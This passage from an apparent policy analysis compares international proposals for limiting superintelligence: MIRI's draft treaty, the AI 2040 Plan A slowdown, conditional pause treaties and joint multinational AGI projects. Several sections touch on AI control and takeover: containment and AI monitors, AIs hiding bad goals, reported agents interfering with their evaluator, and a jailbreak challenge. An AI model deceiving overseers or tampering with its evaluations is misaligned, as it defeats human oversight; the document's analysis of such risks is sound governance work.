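Article XII, the most controversial part, lets members act to stop anyone, including non-members, if there is credible evidence that they are trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. Members should normally begin with trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. If those fail, or there is no time for them, members may sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips, or destroy its data centre in a military strike.

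The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must end once the threat is gone. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and must not use the operation to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action, but a state does not need its permission first.

Scher and colleagues think writing the threat down makes it more likely to deter. They cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Both show that states sometimes use force in this way, but a strike on a data centre in China or the United States would be far more dangerous because those countries have nuclear weapons.

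Under Article XV, a member could leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking machines. Article XII would still apply to it afterward. Scher and colleagues admit that past treaties offer little precedent for such terms, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country that left to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep its chips.

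### Three projects under the rules

Suppose a hospital trains a model to find tumours in scans. It runs eight H100s for about three and a half hours, which comes to roughly 10^20 operations. The cluster is too small to register, the training is far below 10^22 operations, and diagnosis is a permitted field, so the hospital does not have to tell anyone. If it bought 32 chips, it would have to put them in a monitored facility, but it could still train the model without approval.

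Suppose a Brazilian company wants to train a Portuguese language model with 5 × 10^23 operations, which would take 1,000 H100s about six days. Before it starts, the company has to give the agency its code and supervised access to its data. It may use only training methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector must then come to the data centre and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The agency can ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if it sees something worrying. The version published with the book would let the company go ahead if the agency had not replied within 30 days.

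The third project is a frontier model that needs 5 × 10^25 operations to train. This is 50 times the limit, so no inspector could approve it without a special exemption. The company could keep selling access to its existing models from a monitored data centre, but not make large improvements to them. Training the new model in secret on 16 H100s would take about a century. To finish in three months, the company would need to hide about 6,400 H100s.

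### An earlier and simpler treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 2023) had already proposed the 10^24 limit, but it left more for governments to work out later.

| | Miotti, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training | Above 10^24 operations | Above 10^24 operations |
| Supervision starts at | 10^21 | 10^22 |
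| Existing models above the limit | Banned, including their use | Allowed, with limits on further training |
| Response to better methods | Yearly review of the limits | Research ban and adjustable limits |
| Governing body | For later negotiation | US–China council and technical agency |
| Withdrawal | 6 months' notice | 12 months' notice, with loss of large clusters |

The hospital could go ahead under either treaty. The Brazilian company would have an easier time under the 2023 version, because it would answer to its own government rather than to American and Chinese inspectors. But that version would also have banned the use of GPT-4, which people were already using when the draft came out. The newer draft restricts researchers much more, though it is more lenient toward users.

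### Who supports a ban

Miotti now runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban. In September 2026 it published a letter from more than 70 members of the British Parliament to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They asked him to support a ban at home and pursue an international agreement while Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers. The letter backs a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to prohibit the development and operation of superintelligence, but the government opposes it.

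In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that month. It would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal AI department, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). Maura Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes the ban as permanent, whereas MIRI's would end once people had solved the safety problems. Support in Congress also looks narrower than in Britain, since Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026) places the effort on the left of the Democratic Party.

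The best-known appeal from outside parliaments is a statement that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released in October 2025. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

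The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it, while 5% favoured fast development without regulation. This is good evidence that Americans want caution, but much weaker evidence that they want this treaty. The 64% combines people who want proof first with people who want a permanent ban, and it does not show how many would accept foreign inspectors, a ban on some research or decades without better general-purpose models.

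### Lost benefits and a very long halt

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up useful AI and America's lead, and costs the industry and financial markets money. They argue that people could keep today's models and go on developing specialised tools. A hospital could still get better tools for reading scans, but nobody could build a general-purpose system much better than today's at medical research.

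The number of lives lost to a halt depends heavily on how long it lasts. On the previous section's generous assumption that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, about 0.7% of people alive today would die for each year of delay. Over twenty years, that comes to roughly 14%, more than the 10% risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the loss falls to 1.4%, and a halt that removed most of a 10% extinction risk would easily be worth it. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, which makes a long halt more attractive to anyone who counts them. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, and expects AI to prevent nearly all deaths, could accept the 10% figure and still reject a twenty-year halt.

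Scher and colleagues concede that even a five-year halt might reduce the risk a lot. They want governments to prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, and because mass unemployment, misuse and concentrated power would also take years to deal with. Leaders could still end the halt sooner.

Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt this will work, because an AI too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve the problem, and a stronger one might not be trustworthy. But their own plan has a similar difficulty, since researchers would have to work out how to control superintelligence by studying much weaker models during the halt. If some of the hardest problems appear only in more capable systems, the extra time may help less than MIRI hopes.

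### Research freedom and state power

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend the treaty's restrictions as unavoidable. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and some of them work on subjects close to the banned ones. A mathematician who found a faster way to train models might be unable to publish it or teach it to students.

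American law already treats some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. Courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. An AI research ban would probably revive that dispute and affect far more people, since AI methods have many civilian uses.

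The treaty would also help governments keep track of researchers and computing power, which a repressive state could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think it is smaller than the risk of perhaps one to ten people controlling the first superintelligence. The comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive without a treaty and somebody would be able to control it. If nobody could, dictatorship would be a smaller worry than the superintelligence itself.

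### Political will

The draft acknowledges that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and suggests that governments start with less demanding steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. They would then set up hotlines, warn each other of large training runs and test ways of checking compliance, before negotiating binding limits and bringing in other countries.

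MIRI argues that political will is often missing until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. That does happen, but it is a better reason to have a draft ready than to expect a treaty. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for another warning.

Waiting would also make this treaty harder to enforce. It mainly controls the training of new models, because in August 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could do much to advance AI research. They warned that once models could, governments would also have to monitor what people use them for, which is more intrusive and may not be possible. By late 2026, according to Qi, American companies were already using their best models to develop the next ones.

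## The case for a supervised slowdown with a way out

Supporters of a supervised slowdown would let AI develop under inspection until it is considerably stronger than MIRI's ban allows, then hold it at a level where it can help with safety research and people can still contain it. They also want governments to plan from the start for lifting the limits.

The most detailed version is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. This American nonprofit is best known for an earlier scenario in which a race to superintelligence ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Plan A is also a year-by-year story, but *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from around 2030 to 2040.

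### Plan A, stage by stage

| Years | What other countries can see | What developers may do |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Large purchases, sales and holdings of chips, and the insides of data centres | Run existing models, but not train new ones |
| 2030–2035 | Also nearly all training code and methods | Train models up to a ceiling that both governments raise together |
| 2035–2040 | The same | Run AIs as good as top human experts, but not build stronger ones |
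| From 2040 | Also the values built into the best AIs | Move carefully towards superintelligence as regulators loosen the rules |

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the scenario, in which the American president proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. Companies that have bought computing power equal to more than 10,000 H100s, worth about $100 million, declare their chips first. Within a year the two governments have accounted for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power. They lose track of about 1% of the chips sold, find half of those with satellite images, and offer cash and an amnesty for the rest. Each side sends inspectors to the other's data centres and fits devices that would reveal new training. By the end of the year most other countries have joined.

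*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, describes a scenario he helped write in which training restarts in 2030. The same companies still build the models and sell access to them, but must publish almost everything about how they train them. The United States and China raise the ceiling on capabilities at the same rate. Each country regulates its own companies, without a global regulator, and the others can check what it is doing.

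Life under this slowdown would still change very fast. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by 2036–37 and a state dividend would support everyone else.

The pause begins in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. It is meant to give researchers time to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. Until they do, safety depends on containment. Developers keep the AIs in guarded data centres with network connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Alexander concedes that these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

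The contained AIs do most of the alignment research. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a decade probably would not be enough for human researchers alone, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, might need only a few years. It would be hard to tell whether the AIs were trustworthy, because an AI with bad goals might hide them until it no longer had to. Alexander proposes that people first use whatever honest work they can get from the AIs to make them more reliable, and only then rely on them for the harder research. MIRI doubts that this would work, and nobody has yet tested it on AIs as capable as the ones in the scenario.

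In the story, regulators let progress resume in 2040. By then people have handed over so many institutions to AIs that they could no longer shut all the AIs down. The date is only illustrative, and the pause can continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment.

### Why pause so late?

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that stopping too early can be worse than not stopping. Today's leading models are based on the transformer, a design researchers invented in 2017. If governments had ordered a long pause before then, safety researchers would have spent it studying designs that nobody uses now. An early pause can also use up the political will for a later one, while the chips that accumulate during it would make the next race faster.

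An agreement would also let developers choose safer methods that are less efficient. Many current models reason in ordinary language before they answer, which lets people look for signs of deception. A model that reasoned in its own internal code might be more efficient but much harder to monitor. A company in a race might switch to such a model, but the parties to an agreement could ban it and use extra computing power to make up for the lost efficiency.

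The author puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out a ten-year Plan A well, 50% with a crude ten-year cap on computing power and 20% with no slowdown. Another author, Eli Lifland, is less hopeful. Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimates that attempting Plan A from early 2029 gives a 42% chance of a great future and a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, compared with 10% and 25% for a race. Lifland's figures include attempts that go badly, which probably explains much of the difference. All these figures are guesses, but both authors rank Plan A far above racing. They also think governments are unlikely to try it, and the team's estimates of that chance range from 3% to 15%.

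### Why publish the research?

Kokotajlo objects to a world in which a few executives, or one president, control armies of AIs smarter than anyone else. If developers publish their methods, companies in other countries can catch up, and AI becomes an ordinary product with many suppliers. Outsiders can also check that nobody has trained a model to be secretly loyal to its maker. And a company has less reason to rush out a better method if its competitors can copy it immediately.

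The same is true of better safety methods, so publishing them brings back the free-rider problem. *Five counterintuitive insights* suggests heavily subsidizing safety research, or temporarily allowing companies that develop a safety technique to release stronger models.

Publication also helps anyone running a secret project. The author compares three levels of openness, with rough estimates of what each would give away:

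| Policy on training methods | Progress a secret project could copy | Safety information the public would get |
|---|---|---|
| Publish them | 38% | 90% |
| Show them to isolated auditors, who release edited reports | 24% | 40% |
| Show them to isolated auditors, who can send out almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

Plan A uses the first policy. It is meant to limit the damage by making progress depend more on chips than on better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm once it is published.

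By the 2030s the world would have far more chips than in 2029, so if the agreement collapsed, the new race would be faster than the one it had prevented. The authors therefore want the two countries to put their new data centres where the other could easily seize them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own chips there to keep them from its rival, which the scenario calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Both would then return to roughly the computing power they had before.

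Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks such exposed data centres would make a crisis more dangerous. A country can hide nuclear missiles in submarines, so it does not have to fire them at the first alarm, but a country that expected to lose its data centres within hours would be under pressure to act first. Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient sites rather than as countries with their own interests. These are strong objections, but they apply to one part of Plan A. Governments could adopt the declarations, inspections and ceiling without that part, though they would then need another way to prevent a faster race.

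### Pausing only when there is a warning

Other proposals would let development continue until something looked wrong. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which a project would stop if it failed an audit. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set a compute threshold and revise it as methods improved. They would test each model above the threshold at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make the developer pause. The rules would ideally cover military projects. They would also cover any joint international laboratory, which several other proposals exempt.

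This would interfere much less with ordinary development than Plan A, but it depends heavily on the tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in a test's wording can greatly change a model's score, and that Britain's AISI says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They want the institutes to be convinced that a model's risks are acceptable, but the duty to pause begins only when an institute determines that they are not. If the results were inconclusive, as is likely to be common, the institutes would not be convinced, but no pause would be required. The institutes would also have to accept one another's verdicts. A government might not let foreigners examine its most sensitive models, so Washington would often have to trust a Chinese test of a Chinese model.

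Wagman (2026), who once led Israel's agency against money laundering, urged governments in May to make binding commitments before an AI catastrophe instead of after one. In September, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) proposed that the two countries agree in advance on a list of warning signs, and on which development steps would slow or stop when the signs appeared. Examples of warning signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models making cleverer attempts to manipulate their tests, and sudden jumps in the use of chips. Wagman thinks this is easier to negotiate than a permanent speed limit because neither government wants to lose control of its own systems, whatever else they disagree about. The Institute for Security and Technology has done some of the groundwork. Its *Ahead of Beijing* describes a trip to China on which its staff presented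 a method, borrowed from intelligence agencies, for spotting early signs that people are losing control of AI.

Governments would find it hard to agree on how much of each sign should trigger a slowdown. American companies already use their best models to develop the next ones, and Wagman mentions a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. A strict version of the list might therefore require a slowdown on the day it took effect, and a government that wanted to continue would push for a looser one.

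MIRI's treaty would ban the frontier model from the previous section. Under Plan A, its developer would have to stop in 2029 but could resume in 2030 if the model stayed below the ceiling and the developer published its methods. Under the conditional treaty, training could continue as long as the model passed its tests. Under Wagman's pact, it could continue until one of the agreed signs appeared.

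### When would the limits end?

A limit on AI development may achieve nothing if it ends too early, but keeping it too long deprives people of AI's benefits. Finke looked for guidance in eight international agreements. Two protect the environment: the Paris Agreement on climate change, and the ozone convention with its Montreal Protocol. The other six limit weapons: the Washington Naval Treaty on warships, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, START on nuclear arsenals and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on missile defences. None of the eight lists specific criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Most of their rules on ending concern a state that wants to leave early. START had a fifteen-year term, but that term did not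 depend on whether the danger had passed.

Finke proposes four tests for a good ending condition. It should be accurate, meaning it is met only when the risk has fallen, even if companies spend heavily on meeting it and other groups spend heavily on preventing that. Governments should be able to verify that it has been met. It should preserve their sovereignty by leaving a plausible way out if they change their minds. It also helps if the condition has worked in an earlier treaty. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, on the assumption that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

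| The limits end when | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed term runs out | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member leaves, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI stops causing incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Governments have created a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety work has progressed far enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

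A fixed term is easy to check, but developers who expected it to lapse could spend the last years preparing to race. If the limits instead lifted after a period without incidents, anyone who wanted to keep them could cause an incident. A few years without incidents under restricted models would also be weak evidence about the safety of stronger ones.

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for lifting the limits, but somebody has to define it. Governments could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the limits. They might then reject the estimate because they worry more about unemployment than the experts do or are more willing to take risks. A narrower condition would leave less room for dispute. The council might ask for a powerful model with a mathematical proof that it cannot produce certain outputs, one whose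 every answer researchers can explain, or one that nobody can trick into giving dangerous help.

Even the narrow questions are harder to settle than they look. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none got them for all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Governments that relied on the first result would have lifted a treaty's limits too soon.

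Finke recommends that governments postpone choosing among these conditions. The limits would apply immediately and last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The ozone convention also worked in stages, starting with research and leaving binding rules for a later protocol. Finke would put the restrictions first because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

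If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. This gives the least worried government a lot of power, because it could reject every proposal, refuse an extension and wait for the limits to lapse. Finke suggests that the approval of a chosen group of members might be enough, but the United States and China would both expect to be in that group. MIRI's treaty has the opposite bias. Its halt continues until both countries agree to lift it, so one very cautious government could prolong it for decades.

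### Leaving early

Finke would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is meant for a case in which a country outside the agreement that has been far behind buys enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction plan for a frontier data centre of about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, is twelve months, and the fastest anyone has finished a frontier facility is about four. With a longer notice period, the outsider might be ready to train before the members could legally respond.

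Four months is a fairly short notice period. About 28% of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites have one that short or shorter, and MIRI wants twelve months. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's chip purchases. If they could monitor chip sales well, they would see the project coming and could accept a longer period. That would be safer, because a member that just wanted to race could also use the withdrawal clause. China or the United States would already have data centres and could begin training on the day its notice expired, so the other would have only four months to dissuade it or prepare. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave the clause out.

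### It still ends in superintelligence

People who favour a ban object that a supervised slowdown leads to the same outcome as a race. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98% if research continues in anything like its present form. The commenter particularly disliked the rule that companies publish their methods, because someone might use them to find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make inspecting large data centres useless. The commenter wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI research, and American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's laboratories.

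The authors replied that Plan A also restricts dangerous new methods, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader pointed out that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other being able to tell. The authors called a complete shutdown a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

They hesitate mainly because they doubt that a shutdown would last. *Five counterintuitive insights* cites a colleague's estimate that a slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or badly weakening within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed the same, a twenty-year halt would have a 25% chance of surviving. This risk is a good reason to use the time well, but it also applies to Plan A, which needs eleven years between the deal and the restart. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that Plan A, done really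 well, would probably give people enough time to solve alignment, but that they are unlikely to get that time.

### Too much power for governments

Other critics worry about the agreement itself. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay that supports the plan's openness about training, argues that the plan explains in detail how governments would watch each other but says little about how they would settle disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators approve it, American regulators think it is dangerous, and the two presidents threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The essay objects that governments sign agreements so that they can settle such disputes by rules instead of threats.

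One author answered that they would gladly adopt a better procedure, and that even this loose arrangement is better than none. Kokotajlo compares it to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who did not trust each other worked out the details together day by day. That might be enough for a dispute about one training method, but it is much less convincing for the decision in 2040. The plan has no rule for deciding whether to restart if American regulators think researchers have solved alignment and Chinese regulators disagree, and a mistake could be irreversible.

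The essay's other main complaint is about privacy. By the 2030s people would use AI for nearly everything, and most of it would run in data centres that governments could monitor. The plan allows computing power equal to 100,000 H100s for services that guarantee they keep no record of what users ask, and up to a million times as much, equal to 100 billion H100s, for services with no such guarantee. It would also ban more advanced open-weight models, which people could otherwise run on their own machines.

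The authors replied that surveillance would probably be worse in a race, with fewer companies and less public knowledge of how they train their models, and that the only arguably less frightening option was a complete shutdown. They added that Plan A would still work if governments allowed much more private computing and dropped the ban on open weights. But another commenter asked why governments would bother to protect privacy at all. The US has every reason to check that China is not training a forbidden model, but no reason to check whether China monitors its own citizens' conversations.

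## The case for one project run by several governments

A supervised slowdown leaves each country with its own AI developers, so each government has to keep checking that the others are not cheating. Supporters of a joint project would rather remove the rivalry by having several governments build advanced AI together. In the earlier worked example, two states raced because getting ahead was worth 60 to each. If both owned the same project, neither could get ahead, and both would do better by going slowly.

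Supporters also expect that safety researchers who now work for competing companies could share what they learn, and that no single country or company would control the result or keep all the profit. These gains would hold only among the members, so much depends on which governments join.

### Forethought's design

The most detailed design is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would build AGI and then superintelligence. The design is based on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites.

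The project would have nine founding countries. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, because including it would make China less likely to join. Taiwan and China could both buy shares later, as could other governments, companies and individuals.

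| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers | 23% |

Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies and individuals would get profits but no votes. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to build into the AI and when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders on major decisions, but the others could not pass anything against its wishes.

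The United States would hold a two-thirds majority by itself if companies bought the whole 23% and their shares dropped out of the count. It would then have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. Requiring a separate vote of the founders would still protect the allies, but Forethought's draft treaty leaves that requirement out.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. It would own the resulting models and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Outside the project, developers in member countries would need its permission to train a model with more than 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and overseers would check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The frontier model from the earlier sections, at 5 × 10^25 operations, falls well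 below this threshold, so its developer would not need permission. The aim, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to restrict only the most dangerous abilities and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting.

Several safeguards are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the models' weights and divide them among the founders, two thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. The author suspects that Washington would reject the kill switches, and suggests instead letting each founder destroy only its own chips. That would protect the project much less, since the United States would still have its half of the computing power.

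Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they held back from frontier training and did not attack members. They would get some of the profits, cheap access to models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Outside countries that did not meet these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. The arrangement would be temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

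The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to build a rival project. Forethought admits such threats look far-fetched today, but thinks governments might act very differently if they believed AGI was close.

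### Compared with the alternatives

| Alternative | What a joint project does better | What it does worse |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the United States alone | Makes dictatorship harder, has more legitimacy, may have a larger lead | Decides more slowly, has more people who could leak secrets |
| Private companies under regulation | Reduces racing, may protect models better | Concentrates power, may innovate less |
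| A project led by the United Nations | Is easier to agree on, avoids deadlock in the Security Council, concedes less to authoritarian states | Has less legitimacy, is less likely to include China |

Forethought tentatively prefers the joint project to all three, and is least sure about the comparison with regulated companies. The author has since become more hesitant, because AI may speed up AI research less than expected and companies may solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argues that companies with shareholders around the world would be more practical than a joint project modeled on Intelsat, especially if AGI is near.

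### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), is an older and stricter proposal. It would allow only one institution in the world to train models with more than about 10^24 operations. Cloud companies would refuse larger jobs from anyone else, and members would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that had not signed.

MAGIC's researchers would deliberately work slowly, first trying to match existing models of about GPT-4's level with designs they could prove safe. They would move on to somewhat more capable models only if that worked, and would otherwise stop and wait for new ideas. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) adds an emergency switch that could halt training or withdraw a model from use, with regular drills to measure how long that takes. Some similar proposals also restrict the joint institution itself. Scholefield and colleagues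 describe one that would let a shared laboratory train models using up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations and ban anything larger, even there.

| | MAGIC | Forethought's project |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Any country, perhaps with the United States and China leading | Nine founders, then anyone who buys shares and accepts the rules |
| Training elsewhere | Ban above 10^24 operations | Needs permission above 10^27 operations |
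| Who builds the AI | The consortium's own researchers | Companies under contract |
| Pace | Only as fast as safety research allows | Larger training runs, with room to pause later |

Nobody could compete at the frontier under MAGIC, whereas Forethought's design would let companies keep competing below a high limit. A country that refused to join that project could also race if it was willing to lose the trade.

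MAGIC is more open partly because it leaves the hardest questions for later. It has no voting rules, and Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether governments would agree to it. They concede that open membership conflicts with secrecy, and suggest that many countries could join the ban while only a few carefully chosen people did the most advanced research. A country whose scientists were not chosen would have to rely on what the others told it about that research.

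### The first project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that who runs the project matters because whoever builds AGI first might end up running the world. The builders of an AGI have to decide whose instructions it will ultimately follow, and the obvious choice is their own governing board. If the AGI then improves AI research quickly enough, the board may soon control a superintelligence. It could use the superintelligence to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very fast, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. Nobody could then force the board to share its power, though it might choose to.

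Every step of this argument is uncertain. It holds only if people can control AGI and progress is fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one project. If chip shortages slow progress or competitors soon catch up, being first may not matter much.

A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could take it over. A single government is harder to stop, though other countries could threaten it with war or cut off its chip supplies. A coalition is harder still to stop, because many of the countries able to do this would be members. So a joint project is the most likely to become a world government, and the case for it has to be that it would be a better one than a company or a single government would be.

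Forethought draws six conclusions, all of which apply only as far as this scenario is likely:

- Governments should lead, because nobody designed company boards to hold political power.
- Several governments should share control, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.
- They should be democracies. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be good. In the countries most likely to take part, 31% did.
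- The arrangement should be temporary, since people could design a better one later with AGI's help.
- Votes should be fixed and weighted. Otherwise a country could gain votes by creating digital citizens.
- Countries outside should get large benefits and believable promises about their sovereignty, or they may try to steal the models or bomb the data centres.

The third conclusion excludes most of humanity. Forethought answers that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 10^8, whereas going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. That may be a fair measure of how many different moral outlooks would have a say, but it is a poor answer to a Nigerian or a Brazilian with no vote in a government that ruled them. The coalition also does less to prevent autocracy than one might expect from a group of nine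 members, since an authoritarian American president would need the allies' consent only for major decisions.

### Would China join?

A joint project ends the race only if the serious competitors join it. Forethought's proposal leaves China out at first, although China's best models are only about six to eight months behind. As a country in good standing, China would receive roughly 1% of the shares. It could buy more, but never enough to outvote the United States, and it would have to give up its largest training runs. China might well see this as American control with allied funding and race harder. The Soviet Union similarly refused the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear energy.

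One reply is that even a small share of what AGI produces could be worth an enormous amount. Another is that a coalition with much larger training runs might get far enough ahead to pause for months when it mattered. Forethought would accept getting AGI sooner in exchange for that control. But the two replies conflict, because the further ahead the coalition gets, the less reason China has to trust its promises.

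MAGIC could include China from the beginning, but the US and Chinese governments would both have to hand their most advanced work to a shared institution. That is a much bigger step than letting inspectors into each other's data centres.

### Theft, mistakes and seizure

With a single project, a thief would have only one institution to break into, and there would be no competitor to notice its mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues propose cutting the facility off from the internet, dividing staff into separate groups, monitoring their private lives and imprisoning anyone who leaked. They point out that the American military kept the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 to 1946, although some 130,000 people worked on it. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design.

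Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British mission to the Manhattan Project, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, which is an awkward precedent for sharing AI secrets among allies. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a multinational project could stop the technology from spreading, and thought this might be enough to rule the idea out. Forethought agrees that involving more governments could mean more leaks, but thinks that government involvement could provide better security than private companies do. Thieves can now choose among several companies, so one well-guarded multinational project might be safer than the present arrangement even if it leaked more than a purely American project would.

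Mistakes are harder to guard against when one laboratory does all the work. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise. Each extra laboratory would help the consortium catch errors but would also be another site to protect. To reduce the risk of seizure, they recommend a neutral location such as Singapore, though Singapore could hardly defend the facility against a great power.

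### What CERN and Intelsat had in common

States have kept joint projects going for decades, but none like a joint AI project. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, does fundamental research. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, so its members have few secrets to withhold from one another. Its largest machine is unique because it is so expensive, so no one had to ban rival laboratories.

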